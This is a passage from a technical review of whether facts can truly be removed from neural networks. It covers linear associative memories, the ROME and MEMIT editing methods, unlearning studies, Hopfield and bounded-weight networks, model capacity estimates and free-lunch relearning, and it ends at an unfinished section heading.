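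The usual losses train a model to correct its errors, which depend on what the weights already hold. Suppose a memory learns two facts in turn, with answers *u* and *v* and unit keys *a* and *b* that overlap by 0.6. The first write is *ua*ᵀ. The memory now returns 0.6*u* at key *b*, so an error-correcting rule writes (*v* − 0.6*u*)*b*ᵀ for the second fact. If an engineer later subtracts *ua*ᵀ, the memory returns *v* − 0.6*u* at key *b*, which still contains the deleted answer. A memory that had never learned the first fact would hold only *vb*ᵀ. So even a complete log of the writes would not be enough to undo one of them, because later writes would have been different without it.

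In a transformer, the keys also change during training. A middle layer receives its keys from the layers below, which training keeps adjusting, so an early write may have used a key that the finished model no longer produces. The same fact may also appear in thousands of documents, each contributing small updates to many layers. Even in a linear layer, where gradient descent builds key-value entries from its examples, the finished weights contain only the sum of those entries. Fountzoulas therefore argues that deletion from gradient-trained weights cannot be guaranteed without retraining.

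### Evidence that transformers store facts this way

Nichani and colleagues tested their capacity theorems by training small transformers of many shapes on random facts. The number of facts each could learn grew as predicted. A larger attention layer could also make up for a smaller feed-forward layer.

They also proved that a simplified model learns in stages. It first learns which answers suit a relation, for example that "capital of" calls for a capital city, and only later links each country to its own capital. If a larger model learned in the same way, deleting one country's link to its capital would leave the link between "capital of" and capital cities, so the model would still guess some capital. With eight possible answers, it would be right one time in eight, so the score would not have to fall to zero for the removal to have worked.

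*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) proves that a feed-forward layer can recall any one of a subject, a relation and an answer from the other two. Its construction uses three hidden units for each pair of subject and answer, so a developer could delete a pair by switching off its three units. The proof shows only that such weights exist. Training may well produce different weights, since a layer needs far fewer units if pairs share them.

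### Editing a layer as if it were a linear memory

Research on model editing tested the idea on larger networks. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) first looked for where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, recalls a fact. They added noise to the subject of a prompt, so the model usually no longer gave the right answer, and then restored its original internal activity piece by piece. Restoring the output of feed-forward layers at the last token of the subject raised the probability of the right answer by an average of up to 6.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring attention at the same token raised it by at most 1.6 points.

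They then treated the second matrix of one feed-forward layer as a linear memory and changed the value stored under one key. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), uses the formula

*Ŵ* = *W* + Λ(*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (*v* − *Wk*)/(*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

where *v* is the new value and *C* is a matrix of average products between key entries, estimated from Wikipedia text. Including *C* steers the change away from directions that other keys use heavily. With *v* set to zero and *C* to the identity matrix, the formula becomes the one for silencing a cue.

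The key for a subject varies with the words before it, so Meng and colleagues averaged it over 50 short random passages. The edit guarantees the new output only for this average key. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer to the edited statement 99.8% of the time. This is good evidence that a feed-forward layer can hold a new association, but weaker evidence about where the old one was, because a strong new value in one layer can outweigh an old value in another.

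Repeated edits fail in the way that crosstalk would predict. Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge in Superposition*, derived the disturbance that a series of ROME edits causes to any other fact. Each edit adds its change in value multiplied by a coefficient

*p*(*k*ᵢ, *k*ⱼ) = *k*ᵢᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ⱼ/(*k*ᵢᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*ᵢ)

where *k*ᵢ is the edited key and *k*ⱼ is the key of the other fact. This is the key overlap after a rescaling that evens out the directions keys commonly share. If *p* is zero, the edit does no harm. But 100 edits of equal size in unrelated directions, each with *p* = 0.05, disturb a fact by about half the size of one edit. According to Hu and colleagues, ROME and its successor MEMIT make a model unusable after dozens or hundreds of successive edits.

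Measurements of *p* among 128 facts in eleven models showed overlap in every layer. Most values were close to zero, with a few very large ones, and larger models in the same family had less overlap. This pattern is superposition, in which a network represents more items than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are nearly at right angles.

One of the largest overlaps, 1.00, was between the poet Vladimir Mayakovsky and the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky in the first layer of GPT-J. An edit in that layer that changed one man's native language to French would also change the other's. "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" also had an overlap of 1.00. Hu and colleagues attribute such cases to related knowledge. Spelling may be a simpler explanation, since both names in each pair end in the same characters and ROME takes its key from the last token of the name. At the first layer, the model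 has done little to combine that token with the earlier ones.

### Edited models that return to the old answer

Later work found that a model can often still be prompted to give the old answer after a successful edit. Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, call this superficial editing. In their example, an edited model completes "The President of the United States is" with the new answer, but returns to the old one if the prompt begins with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

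They tested seven editing methods on Llama 3 8B. When a Wikipedia summary of the old answer came before the question, models edited with PMET and AlphaEdit, two of the newest methods, reverted to that answer in 70% and 73% of cases, compared with 55% for ROME. The researchers kept only prompts that had already made at least one edited model revert, so these figures don't estimate how often edits fail in ordinary use.

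The results partly fit the linear picture. The added text weakened the new answer in the early layers, at the subject's position, as it would if it had moved the key away from the edited key. But the old answer mostly appeared in later layers, through particular attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer). Switching off the most active of these heads in the ROME-edited model reduced the old answer's probability from 57% to 36%.

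Xie and colleagues conclude that the attention heads encode the original knowledge. They may be right, but every prompt in the test mentioned the old answer, and attention heads can copy words from a prompt. Separating the two explanations would require giving the same prompts to a model that had never learned the fact. The same pattern appeared in unlearned versions of a smaller Llama model, where removing the most important 10% of directions in the heads cut the old answer's probability from 54% to 29%.

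### Damage to facts that nobody asked to delete

Overlap can harm unrelated facts during unlearning, just as it does during editing. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how unlearning affects entities whose internal representations overlap strongly with those of the entities being removed. They applied gradient ascent and NPO to Llama and Qwen models with seven to eight billion weights, and scored answers from 0 (wrong) to 1 (right).

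Scores for the overlapping entities fell by an average of 0.33, although no request had named them. Scores for unrelated entities fell by 0.08. When the researchers instead removed the same number of randomly chosen entities, scores for the overlapping group fell by 0.05. This comparison does not control for how thoroughly the model forgot the deleted entities, so stronger forgetting could explain some of the difference.

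A reviewer would have trouble predicting the damage from the names, because the linked names shared few letter sequences and were only moderately similar in meaning. The damaged models often still answered fluently but described something else, so a developer who checked only the entities in the request could miss the damage. In the linear memory, such damage depends on the overlap between keys, whatever the keys represent.

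### When gradient-based forgetting takes hold

Overlap between the forget set and the retain set can also stop a model from forgetting at all. Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, analysed a method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They asked whether a model moved slightly away from its trained weights returns to them or moves further away.

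Near those weights, each example's gradient is proportional to the curvature of its loss. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1, ascent on the forget set is weighted 0.3, training on the retain set is weighted 0.7, and every curvature is 1. In a direction that both sets use, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − 0.1 × (0.7 − 0.3) = 0.96, so the model moves back toward those weights. In a direction that only the forget set uses, each step multiplies it by 1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.03, so the model moves away.

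Chang and Khanna's theorems also account for the noise from using a small random batch at each step. Chang and Khanna define coherence as a measure of how much different examples share directions of curvature. For a linear memory with one output and squared error, the coherence of two examples is exactly the size of their key overlap. The more coherent the two sets are, the more curvature or noise it takes to push the model away from its old solution. They prove a threshold beyond which the model must leave that solution, and show that this threshold cannot be much improved in general.

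A further prediction is that examples a model has memorised individually are easier to forget than examples that share a strong common pattern. The theorem behind this gives only modest support, because it compares upper limits on coherence at two extremes, and those limits differ by at most a factor of two. Chang and Khanna also found experimental support by training an image classifier on pictures with different amounts of added noise, reasoning that more noise forces more memorisation. After 300 steps of unlearning, the average loss on the forget set was 0.39 with the least noise and 1.49 with the most, although repeated runs varied widely.

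Chang and Khanna tested only image classifiers and artificial data, so the prediction may not hold for language models. They also count an attempt at removal as successful once the model leaves its old solution, even if the information is still in its weights or its other abilities are badly damaged.

### Limits of the linear picture

The algebra treats one matrix in isolation, with fixed keys, and editing methods add a further assumption. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) explains that MEMIT takes the trained matrix to be the least-squares solution for the facts it already holds, meaning the matrix with the smallest total squared error on them. Developers, however, train the whole model to predict text and never solve that problem for any single layer. Assuming this lets MEMIT calculate an edit without a list of the stored facts, but any guarantee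 that the edit leaves those facts intact depends on that assumption.

The assumption that keys stay fixed poorly describes unlearning by further training. In *Dissecting Fine-Tuning Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hong, Zou and colleagues (2024) used two such methods to remove well-known concepts from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B. They then restored parts of the original model and scored how far its output returned, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Restoring the original value vectors, five layers at a time, scored less than 0.001. Restoring the coefficients, which set how strongly each value contributes, scored 0.8 or more in the last two or three layers. Restoring the coefficients and the attention activity together scored more than 0.9.

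The high scores are harder to interpret because the restored coefficients came from the original model while it was answering the same question, so they could have encoded the answer. The near-zero score is more informative because it means that changes to the stored values contributed almost nothing to the apparent forgetting. Training had mainly changed which values the model used.

*Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) likewise found that the internal activity for a given input hardly changed in the first two thirds of the layers and diverged sharply only in the last third. Neither result proves that the content survives in usable form. But deleting a fact from the linear memory means changing the matrix that holds the values, and training left those values largely unchanged in these models. A cue that restores the old coefficients could therefore bring the answer back.

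## Forgetting by overwriting in a network of limited capacity

Subtracting a pattern or silencing a key requires knowing what to delete. Another approach is to keep training the network on new material until it overwrites the old. This looks promising because a network with limited capacity must lose something if it keeps learning. The learning rule determines what the network loses and whether any trace survives.

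### Total loss at a load of 0.138

In an ordinary Hopfield network, new patterns interfere with all stored patterns equally instead of replacing the old ones. Every pattern has a signal of 1 whatever its age, and each new pattern adds the same amount of crosstalk to all the others. When the load passes about 0.138 patterns per neuron, recall of every pattern fails at once. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (Zenke and Laborieux, 2024) compares this "blackout catastrophe" to a magnet abruptly losing its magnetism when heated.

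At a load of 0.138, the signal is still 2.7 times the crosstalk's standard deviation, and a network started in a stored pattern would get only about 0.4% of its units wrong in one step. As with a partly subtracted pattern, those errors then cause others. Just below this load, the errors stop spreading when about 1.6% of the units are wrong, but just above it they keep spreading until the network has left the pattern.

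After the collapse, the weights still contain every pattern's term at full strength. A large network with a load of 0.15 can recall none of its patterns, but if an engineer subtracts enough of them to lower the load to 0.13, the network will recall all the rest. Overloading a Hopfield network therefore suppresses patterns without erasing them, which is why dreaming can make many of the lost patterns stable again.

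Zenke and Laborieux warn that "catastrophic forgetting" refers to this total collapse in Hopfield networks, but in deep learning it means that new learning quickly displaces old. Gradual displacement prevents the collapse in a Hopfield network by keeping the load below the threshold. A designer can achieve it by dropping the oldest terms, shrinking all the weights slightly before each new pattern, or limiting how large a weight can grow.

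### A network that keeps only recent patterns

Parisi (1986), in *A memory which forgets*, limited the size of the weights. When a new pattern arrives, each weight changes according to

*J*ᵢⱼ ← clip(*J*ᵢⱼ + ξᵢξⱼ/√*N*)

where clip turns any value above a bound *A* into *A*, and any value below −*A* into −*A*. In a network of 10,000 units with a bound of 0.35, each weight moves in steps of 0.01. A weight already at 0.35 stays there if the new pattern would raise it and drops to 0.34 if the pattern would lower it.

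With a suitable bound on its connection weights, the network can learn an endless stream of random patterns without collapsing. In Parisi's simulations it could retrieve about the last 0.04*N* patterns, or 40 in a network of 1,000 units. An ordinary Hopfield network of that size can hold about 138, but only if it stops learning before it exceeds that limit.

Lepre (2026), in *Thermodynamics of Forgetting in a Bounded Hopfield Network*, explains why the older patterns go. The clipped network behaves like a Hopfield network in which each pattern's weight falls with age, with some extra noise from the clipping. If *xN* other patterns have arrived since a given pattern, its weight is

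Λ(*x*) = (8/π²) Σ (1/*n*²) exp(−*n*²π²*x*/(8*A*²))

where the sum runs over odd *n*. The newest pattern has a weight of 1. The noise is the same for patterns of every age, with a variance of *A*²/3 before any feedback from wrong units. Old patterns therefore become unretrievable because their own signal fades, whereas in an ordinary Hopfield network the signal stays constant and the noise grows.

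The table applies these formulas to a network of 1,000 units with a bound of 0.351.

| Later patterns | Weight left | Signal in standard deviations of noise | Retrievable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 4.9 | yes |
| 10 | 77% | 3.8 | yes |
| 40 | 55% | 2.7 | only just |
| 100 | 30% | 1.5 | no |
| 300 | 4% | 0.2 | no |
| 1,400 | under 0.0002% | 0.0 | no |

Raising the bound makes patterns fade more slowly but also increases the noise. Lepre calculates that the memory horizon, the greatest age at which a pattern is still retrievable, peaks at 0.0405*N* with a bound of 0.351. With a bound above 0.755, the network cannot retrieve even the newest pattern. Random noise in the units' updates shortens the horizon, by a factor of ten at the highest level Lepre compared, but hardly changes the best bound.

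These calculations assume replica symmetry, so they are approximate at low noise levels. Lepre also trained networks of up to 6,400 units with Parisi's rule and started them from patterns with 10% of the units flipped. Without noise in the updates, the measured horizons agreed with the theory when extrapolated to very large networks. At the highest noise level, the horizons were shorter than predicted but came closer to the prediction as the networks grew.

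Earlier simulations that Lepre cites found that a pattern's basin of attraction shrinks exponentially with its age. The network therefore stops recovering an ageing pattern from badly damaged cues while it can still hold the pattern if started close enough to it. Testing only with damaged cues would lead to the conclusion that the pattern was lost too soon. In a related network described in *Paradoxical increase of capacity due to spurious overlaps in attractor networks* (2025), every cue for a sufficiently old pattern leads to the newest pattern instead, so the old pattern appears to a user to be completely replaced, even if traces of it remain in the weights.

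### How long a trace lasts

When Parisi's network loses the ability to retrieve a pattern, more than half of that pattern's weight remains. Someone with a copy of the pattern can detect it long after that, using the same average of ξᵢ*h*ᵢ that reveals a partly subtracted pattern. On a scale where the newest pattern scores 1, a pattern in the 1,000-unit network scores about 0.04 after the network has stored 300 more. A pattern the network never stored scores 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.009.

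Clipping eventually removes the trace of a pattern. Suppose two copies of a network learn the same stream, except that one copy skips a single pattern. Almost every weight then differs by one step between the copies. Each difference lasts until the weight in one copy is at a limit and a new pattern would push it further. That weight stays where it is, while its counterpart moves one step and reaches the same limit. The two weights then remain identical, whatever patterns both copies learn next.

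Lepre's Λ(*x*) is also the probability that a weight still differs from its counterpart in the retrained reference network. A network of 1,000 units has about 500,000 weights, and after 1,400 later patterns, fewer than one weight still differs on average. Soon afterwards the two networks are almost certainly identical. This is removal in the strict sense, and it needs no copy of the pattern, but it takes about 35 times as many new patterns as making the pattern unretrievable.

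Unlike clipping, shrinking the weights does not by itself erase old patterns. If a network multiplies every weight by 0.97 before adding each new pattern, an old pattern's term becomes smaller but never reaches zero. An engineer who has the later patterns can subtract them at their reduced strengths, which leaves the old network's weights multiplied by a constant. Because each unit depends only on the sign of its input, the resulting network retrieves the old patterns as well as the old one did. With shrinking, only rounding can prevent this recovery. Clipping prevents it because different earlier weights can end up at the same value, and the engineer then cannot tell which one the network had.

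Removal by clipping also requires enough variety in the new material. If the network repeats an even number of retained patterns in a fixed order, some weights receive as many upward as downward steps in each cycle. If these weights never reach a limit, they return to the same value after each cycle and keep the old pattern's contribution indefinitely. A developer therefore cannot rely on rehearsing retained material in place of training on new content.

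### How many facts a matrix can hold

The linear associative memory has a different kind of capacity limit. Nichani and colleagues showed that a *d* × *d* matrix can hold nearly *d*² facts. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*, found the exact threshold for large matrices with random keys and values. Some matrix gives the right answer to all *n* facts if *d*² is greater than 2*n* log *n*, but none does if *d*² is smaller.

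The threshold arises because the memory returns whichever answer scores highest. The right answer scores about 1, while the scores of the wrong answers are scattered around zero with a standard deviation of about √*n*/*d*. The highest of *n* such scores is about √(2 log *n*) standard deviations above zero, and it reaches 1 when *d*² = 2*n* log *n*.

For *d* = 1,000, this gives the best possible matrix a capacity of about 46,000 facts, or 67,000 with a correction that Barnfield and colleagues conjecture for matrices of finite size. For the plain sum of writes, their proof guarantees success only up to about 13,000 facts.

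A matrix past this threshold can still contain a lot of information about every fact. By another of their formulas, a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix can hold about 123,000 facts and still rank the right answer in the top 1% for nearly all of them. It would often pick a wrong answer from the full list, but given the right answer and three random wrong ones, it would score the right one highest at least 97% of the time. A model that no longer produces a fact unprompted may therefore still pass a multiple-choice test on it.

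Random vectors are a simplification, but *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) found similar scaling with vectors from the middle layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model. However, the paper stored the facts in a feed-forward layer built for the purpose, so the result does not show how efficiently the model's own layers store facts.

### How many bits a language model stores

Researchers usually express a language model's capacity in bits per parameter, where a parameter is a trainable number such as a weight. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random sequences, which have no regularities to learn. A model can assign such a sequence a higher probability than chance only if it has stored information about that sequence, and the size of the increase shows how many bits it stored. As they added sequences, the total information stored levelled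 off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

Other measurements range from about 0.5 to 4:

- The most recent, by Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, gives 0.5 to 1 bit. They count only sequences that a model predicts with at least 90% accuracy.
- Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, obtained 2.04 to 2.19 bits for their larger sets of facts. They required perfect recall, tuned the training extensively and showed each fact up to 40,000 times.
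- *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports 0.78 bits for random labels.
- Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, measured 3.95 bits when they trained all the weights of a small, already pretrained model on random sequences.

Training time explains some of the spread. Basareh and colleagues cite earlier work in which models stored 2 bits per parameter after seeing each fact 1,000 times, but only 1 bit after 100 times. The figures also measure different things, so none is a universal constant.

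These figures still give a rough idea of what overwriting a large model would involve. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with eight billion parameters can store about two gigabytes. To fill that space, a developer would need two gigabytes of incompressible new material and might have to train the model on it a thousand times. Doing so would probably ruin the model's other abilities.

Even this would not guarantee removal. *MLPs are Hebbians* uses a counting argument. A model with *W* parameters of *b* bits each has at most 2^(*bW*) possible settings, so new content is certain to displace everything else only if it determines all *bW* bits. Developers commonly store each parameter in 16 bits, and training fills at most about four of them with retrievable content. Morris and colleagues found that doubling the precision from 16 to 32 bits raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.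 A model can therefore be full by their measure and still have room for traces of older content.

### Whether spare capacity protects old content

Nguyen and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on 100,000 random sequences of 100 bits each, then switched to a new set of the same size. The models learned the new set and lost the old one. This result counts against the simplest form of the idea that a model with spare capacity will keep its old content through further training because it has room for the new.

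The two sets together contain 20 million bits. Their largest model had 57 million parameters, enough for about 28 million bits at the lower end of their estimate, so it had room for both. The spare capacity did not preserve recall of the old set because training on the new set reduces only the error on the new set and can change weights that the old content uses.

The experiment does not settle whether the old sequences were still in the final model's weights. Nguyen and colleagues combined the final model's attention layer with feed-forward weights saved before the switch, and recall of the old set rose above chance. This suggests that the saved weights held the sequences. But because those weights predate the switch, the recovery does not show that any of the content survived in the final model. As *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) points out, accuracy at one moment in training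 cannot distinguish erased knowledge from hidden knowledge.

Spare weights may still affect what relearning can recover, as distinct from what the model can recall unaided. Further training cannot overwrite old content if it freezes the original weights and trains only adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Tan and colleagues found that adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per trainable parameter when trained long enough. Removing an adapter restores the original model exactly, however much new content the adapter holds.

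Evidence from ordinary pretraining does not suggest that language models simply lose their oldest content first. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) studied Pythia, a family of models with published training checkpoints, and found that much of their memorisation happened very early in pretraining. Disabling a small set of parameters that were influential at that stage removed memorisation from the finished models. Later text had therefore not simply overwritten the early content, although later repetitions may have refreshed the passages that were repeated often.

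Models forget individual records during training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) tracked which email addresses it could extract from models as training progressed, and found repeated cycles of forgetting and memorisation. Morris and colleagues predict that most modern language models have trained on too much data for anyone to tell reliably whether a typical text was included. This is some evidence that training on large amounts of data leaves little detectable trace of an average text. The evidence is weaker for unusual or often repeated texts, which are more likely to prompt deletion requests.

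The closest experiment to deliberate overwriting is in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024), which trained language models on one random string after another. The models forgot earlier strings as they learned new ones, but forgetting slowed as the number of strings grew. If that trend continued, each new string would displace less old content than the last. The experiment measured only recall, so it could not show whether the forgotten strings had left a trace.

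No published experiment appears to have tested overwriting as a removal method. A suitable test would train one model on the unwanted content and another on different content of the same kind, give both the same long course of new material, and then compare how quickly they learn the unwanted content. An untrained model would be the wrong comparison, because a model with enough practice at memorising could learn the unwanted content quickly even if no trace of it remained. Nguyen and colleagues found that practice at memorising random sequences makes a transformer faster at memorising new ones, and after the switch their largest model learned some from a single presentation.

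## Relearning part of a forgotten list

Retraining a network on a forgotten fact gives it the answer, so a correct response afterwards doesn't show that the network had retained any trace of the fact. A tester can avoid this problem by retraining on only some of the forgotten facts and testing the network on the others. In *Free-Lunch Learning*, Stone and Jupp (2007) used the title phrase for any improvement on the others, and proved when simple linear networks must show it. Their proofs also show how much the result depends on what caused the forgetting.

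### Retraining on half the old associations, or a tenth

Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski first described the effect in 1986. They trained a network to link 20 written words to their meanings, damaged it, and retrained it on 18 of the words. Its performance on the other two also improved.

Hinton and Plaut (1987), in *Using Fast Weights to Deblur Old Memories*, studied how relearning part of a forgotten list affects recall of the rest. They trained a network with 10 input units, 100 hidden units and 10 output units on 100 associations, each linking one random string of ten zeros and ones to another. They then trained it on five new associations without rehearsing the old ones, which damaged its recall of the old set. Finally, they retrained it on 50 of the original 100. Early in this retraining, the error on the other 50 fell almost as fast as the error on the 50 in training. The same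 happened when they retrained on only ten and tested the other 90.

The strings were random, so the retrained associations contained no information about the others. Hinton and Plaut attributed the result to distributed storage. Learning the five new associations had moved many weights away from their old values, and every old association depended on many of those weights. Correcting the error on a few old associations moved the weights back toward those values, which helped the rest.

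Hinton and Plaut wanted to use the effect to bring back old memories temporarily. They gave each connection a slow weight, which held long-term knowledge, and a fast weight, which lost 1% of its value after every update. Retraining could then cancel the recent changes to the slow weights by putting a correction in the fast weights. As the correction decayed, the five new associations returned. The network therefore held both sets, and the new learning had only suppressed the old one. According to Hinton and Plaut, the analysis applies equally to ordinary networks with one weight per connection.

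### Two lines in weight space

A network with two inputs, one output and two weights is enough to show why retraining on one association can help another. Each pair of weights is a point on a plane. The points that give the right output for one association form a straight line, and those for a second association form another. When the network has learned both, its weights are at the point where the lines cross.

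Suppose noise now moves the weights to a random point on a circle around the crossing. A little retraining on the first association moves them straight toward the first line. From most of the circle, this also brings them closer to the second line. If the two input vectors are 60° apart, the step helps the second association at two thirds of the points on the circle and harms it at the rest. If the inputs are at right angles, the step doesn't affect the second association.

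Hinton and Plaut calculated the average size of this benefit for a linear network without hidden units. When each element of an input vector is 0 or 1 with equal probability, two random vectors typically have an overlap of 0.5 after normalisation. Retraining one association gives the other, on average, 0.25 of the improvement it would get from its own retraining. This is the square of the overlap, because the overlap determines both how much of the correction carries over to the second input and how similarly the noise has damaged the two associations.

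With 50 associations in retraining, an untrained one gets this benefit 50 times. A retrained one gets its own full correction plus 49 such benefits. The predicted ratio of the two improvements is

(50 × 0.25)/(1 + 49 × 0.25) ≈ 0.94

and it agreed well with Hinton and Plaut's simulations of networks without hidden units. For ten retrained associations, the same formula gives 0.77.

These ratios hold only at the start of retraining. As the weights approach the first line, the circle of possible positions flattens into an ellipse, and further steps are less likely to help the second association, so the final benefit can be much smaller than the early one. In a very large linear network with overlaps of 0.5, retraining on 50 associations until the network recalls them perfectly removes only about 49% of the squared error on the others.

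The input vectors overlap because they are made of zeros and ones, which gives them all a common direction. If the inputs are +1 and −1 instead, random vectors are nearly at right angles in a large network, and the expected benefit to one association from retraining another is inversely proportional to the number of inputs. An informal re-implementation, cybertronai's *Fast weights with rehearsal*, used such inputs in a 50-input linear network. After interference, it retrained the network on five of 20 associations. Over 30 runs, the share of correct output bits rose by 22 percentage points for the retrained associations and by 0.9 points for the others. Hinton and Plaut point out that larger networks can make up for the weaker overlap between pairs if the number of stored and retrained associations grows with the number of inputs.

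### The free-lunch theorems

Stone and Jupp analysed relearning that runs to completion. Their network has *n* weights leading to one output unit, and it first learns two sets of random associations perfectly. The sets contain *n*₁ and *n*₂ associations, with *n*₁ + *n*₂ no greater than *n*. To model forgetting, Stone and Jupp add random noise to the weights, equally likely to point in any direction. The network then relearns the second set, and their theorems concern its error on the first set.

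The main result follows from how gradient descent trains a linear network. Training on an association changes the weights only along that association's input vector, so relearning *n*₂ associations can move the weights only within the space that their input vectors span. Relearning continues until those associations have no error left, which removes all the noise within that space. Noise with no preferred direction has, on average, *n*₂/*n* of its squared length in an *n*₂-dimensional space, so relearning removes the same share of the expected squared error on the associations that the network did not relearn.

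For example, if a network with 100 weights relearns 90 associations, the average squared error on the others falls by 90%. With 1,000 weights it falls by only 9%, which reduces the typical output error by less than 5%. Stone and Jupp infer that pruning unused connections would strengthen the effect.

They also proved that improvement is always more likely than deterioration. They paired each noisy set of weights with its mirror image, reflected across the space of weights that fit the relearned associations. Relearning takes both to the same final point, and the two changes in error on the first set of associations never add up to an increase. So if relearning makes the first set of associations worse from one starting point, it must make them better from the mirror image, which is just as likely to occur. With two weights and one association in each set, the chance of improvement is 0.68.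 This chance approaches 1 as the network grows, if *n*₁ and *n*₂ stay in fixed proportion to *n*.

In a network with several output units, *n* is the number of weights leading to each unit, not the total. Even with this smaller *n*, the theorem predicts little recovery in a large layer if forgetting resembles random noise. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, relearning 100 facts would remove about 2.4% of the squared error on the rest. The share could be higher in a real model, where keys cluster in some directions. But if relearning a few facts restores most of the others, the forgetting probably didn't resemble random noise.

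### Recovery from new material

A network can improve on an old association without relearning others from the same list. In *Unicycling Helps Your French*, Harvey and Stone (1995) trained the same kind of network as Hinton and Plaut on 100 associations, damaged its recall, and found that training it on five new associations improved its recall of the old ones. The title jokingly applies this result to people, supposing that they work the same way and use the same neurons for both skills.

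The explanation is again geometric. Suppose forgetting has moved the weights a distance *r* from their old position in a random direction. Training on something new then pulls them toward a third point, unrelated to that direction. This at first brings the weights closer to their old position, unless the third point lies more than *r* from the old position, measured along that direction, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions.

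The experiments showed a weaker effect than this argument predicts. When Harvey and Stone caused the forgetting by training on other new associations, one pass through the unrelated material improved performance on the old associations in 63% of 380 runs, but the proportion fell below half after the fifth pass. When they caused it by adding random noise, the proportion was 65% after one pass and stayed above half for all 50 passes. These percentages measure how often performance improved, not by how much.

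By Stone and Jupp's last theorem, the expected benefit from learning *n*₂ new associations is no greater than from relearning *n*₂ old ones, and it can be negative. Both remove the same amount of noise on average, but the new answers also disturb the old associations. An experiment on free-lunch learning thus needs a control in which the network learns new items of the same kind. Whether unrelated text restores unlearned content in language models is a separate and disputed question, which *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) examines.

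A second control has to rule out generalisation. If the facts share a rule or common features, a network could infer some of the missing answers from the retrained ones, even if it had never learned them. In *Recovery of unrehearsed items in connectionist models* (1998), Atkins and Murre distinguished recovery, which depends on the original learning, from generalisation, which does not. They found recovery without generalisation only in networks with hidden units. Across the learning conditions they tested, recovery was greater when the weights moved further back toward their original values.

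cybertronai's *Grapheme-sememe synthetic word reading*, an informal re-implementation of the 1986 experiment, trained a network on 20 words, set half its weights permanently to zero, and retrained it on 18 of the words. Over 30 runs, the average share of correct output bits for the other two words rose from 80.5% to 82.5%, with changes in single runs ranging from −10 to +15 percentage points. Some or all of the gain could be generalisation, because the word meanings shared features and the gain disappeared when the meanings were unrelated. An average gain of 2 points after 50 passes of retraining also became a loss of 5 points after 200. The weak result does not refute Hinton and Sejnowski's, because this version used backpropagation, whereas they used a Boltzmann machine, a network with random unit states.

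### Forgetting by shrinking the weights

In *Falling towards Forgetfulness*, Stone and Jupp (2008) changed one step of their earlier analysis by multiplying every weight by the same factor, such as 0.5, instead of adding noise. Relearning some of the associations then made performance on the rest worse on average. This almost always happened in large networks where the numbers of relearned and remaining associations were in fixed proportion to *n*.

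This happens because the two kinds of forgetting produce different patterns of error. Random noise affects overlapping inputs in similar ways, so if one output is too low, the output for a similar input probably is too, and correcting the first tends to help the second. Halving the weights instead moves every output halfway to zero. If two inputs overlap positively but their right answers are +1 and −1, the first output is now too low and the second too high. Correcting the first raises both outputs, which makes the second worse.

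Stone and Jupp assumed that the answers were random and independent, so a correction was equally likely to push another output the right way or the wrong way. Such corrections raise the average squared error, because a push the wrong way adds more than an equal push the right way removes. For a network of 100 weights that relearns 50 of its 100 associations, they predicted that the average squared error on the other 50 would roughly double, and their simulations followed the predicted trend. If overlapping inputs shared the same answer, their errors would point the same way after shrinking, and relearning one would usually help the other.

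### Mixed evidence from people

Psychologists have long distinguished what a person has stored from what the person can access, and *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* links current work on neural networks to this distinction. In 1987, Hinton and Plaut knew of no well-controlled study of whether relearning part of a list helps people remember the rest. Stone later ran one with two colleagues. Volunteers learned the positions of letters on a scrambled computer keyboard, waited until they had partly forgotten them, and relearned some. Their memory for the other positions improved more than in a control condition where they learned something new. Stone and Jupp also cite two treatment studies of surface dyslexia, a reading disorder, as evidence of this kind of recovery.

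Other studies found no effect or the opposite effect. Atkins (2001), in *What happens when we relearn part of what we previously knew?*, compared two classes of memory model. Models that adjust their weights to reduce error across a whole list predict that relearning some items will improve memory for the rest, while models that store each item separately, by adding it to memory, predict that relearning will impair it. Atkins's own study of people broadly supported the second class. Showing people part of a list they have learned can also reduce their recall of the rest. Stone and Jupp suggest that differences in materials and procedures may explain the conflicting results, since some studies tested recall and others recognition.

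The Hebbian rule of a Hopfield network is one of the additive models. Storing a pattern a second time doubles its term in the weights, even if the network already recalled it correctly, and so adds crosstalk to every other pattern. If an engineer stores half the patterns again in a large network with a load of 0.05, the signal of each remaining pattern falls from 4.5 to 2.8 times the standard deviation of its crosstalk. Free-lunch learning therefore requires a rule that corrects errors, as well as distributed storage. Developers train language models with such a rule. Nobody knows what learning rule people use, so the conflicting evidence from people is a poor guide to how language models will behave.

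### Which kind of forgetting unlearning resembles

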